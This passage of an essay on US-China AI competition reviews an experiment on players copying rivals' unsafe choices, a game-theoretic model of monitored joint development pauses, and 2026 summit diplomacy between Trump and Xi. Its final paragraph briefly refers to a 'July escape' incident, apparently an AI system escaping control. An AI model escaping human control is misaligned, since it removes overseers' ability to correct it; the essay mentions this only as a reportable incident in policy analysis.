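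The opponent's behavior was a better predictor. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of doing the same were a little under twice as high. Players were more likely to switch to safe development if their opponents had been safe. This provides some support for reassurance, at least when each side can see what the other is doing.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each additional step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafely, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment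 should test them before anyone relies on them.

The game also differs from a race between countries in important ways. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe could hurt both sides. The players knew exactly what their opponents had chosen, but governments may know very little about each other's unreleased models. Each player also decided alone, without ministries, companies or voters to answer to. The experiment shows that some people copy a competitor's carelessness, but it doesn't show how the Chinese government would react to a six-week American test.

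### Restraint that binds both countries

An agreement would remove the need to guess China's response if each country could check that the other was complying. Gan's model of two countries shows why checking is essential. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly races while the other pauses, the one racing gets 3.2 and the other 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

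Even mediocre monitoring can change this. If a secret advance has a 32 percent chance of discovery in time for the other country to restart its own research, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. That would deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats could catch up in 12 months at the start, but in 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 if it waits two. That leaves the other country less time to react, so monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan acknowledges that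 no evidence guides some of the values behind these payoffs, but the general lesson that monitoring gets harder as a pause continues is useful for designing long pauses, such as the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's proposed US-China agreement.

A joint pause isn't much safer than a unilateral one if both are short. In the same model, a twelve-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent if both countries take part and 29 percent if only the leader does. But a joint pause can last longer without the leader being overtaken. A 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes, though the chance is still 79 percent if the danger continues until both have finished.

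### The diplomatic record in 2026

The two governments moved a little closer to cooperation when they agreed to start a dialogue on AI after their presidents met in Beijing in May. Matt Sheehan hoped the dialogue would encourage "safety in parallel." The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to use the September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

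A slowdown looked unlikely before the September summit. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Altman tried to flatter the two presidents by suggesting they could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Trump wrote on September 14, the day of the Foreign Ministry's "fearmongering" remark, that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

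When Xi came to the White House on September 24, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump ruled out anything more ambitious within days. On September 26, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On September 29, the day he signed the White House Accord, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Calls for him to reconsider continued into October without success.

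Trump's reasoning is a sound objection to sharing technology, since a leader has more to lose from that than a follower, but a poor objection to safety measures. If the United States really leads by a lot, a six-week test has very little chance of deciding the race, and the country can safely find out whether China would respond to restraint. Trump's argument against cooperation therefore undermines the argument that the race is too close for caution.

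Xi's appeals are also weak evidence of what China would do. A country that is behind gives up little by asking the country ahead to be careful, and Xi called for human control of AI, not for slower development. Accepting inspections of Chinese data centers would be much stronger evidence. On November 19, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Xi again urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, and Trump again opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

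American officials could still use the safety channel to gather evidence about whether China's conduct is fixed. They could report incidents like the July escape, which are public anyway, and see whether Chinese officials begin to report their own.
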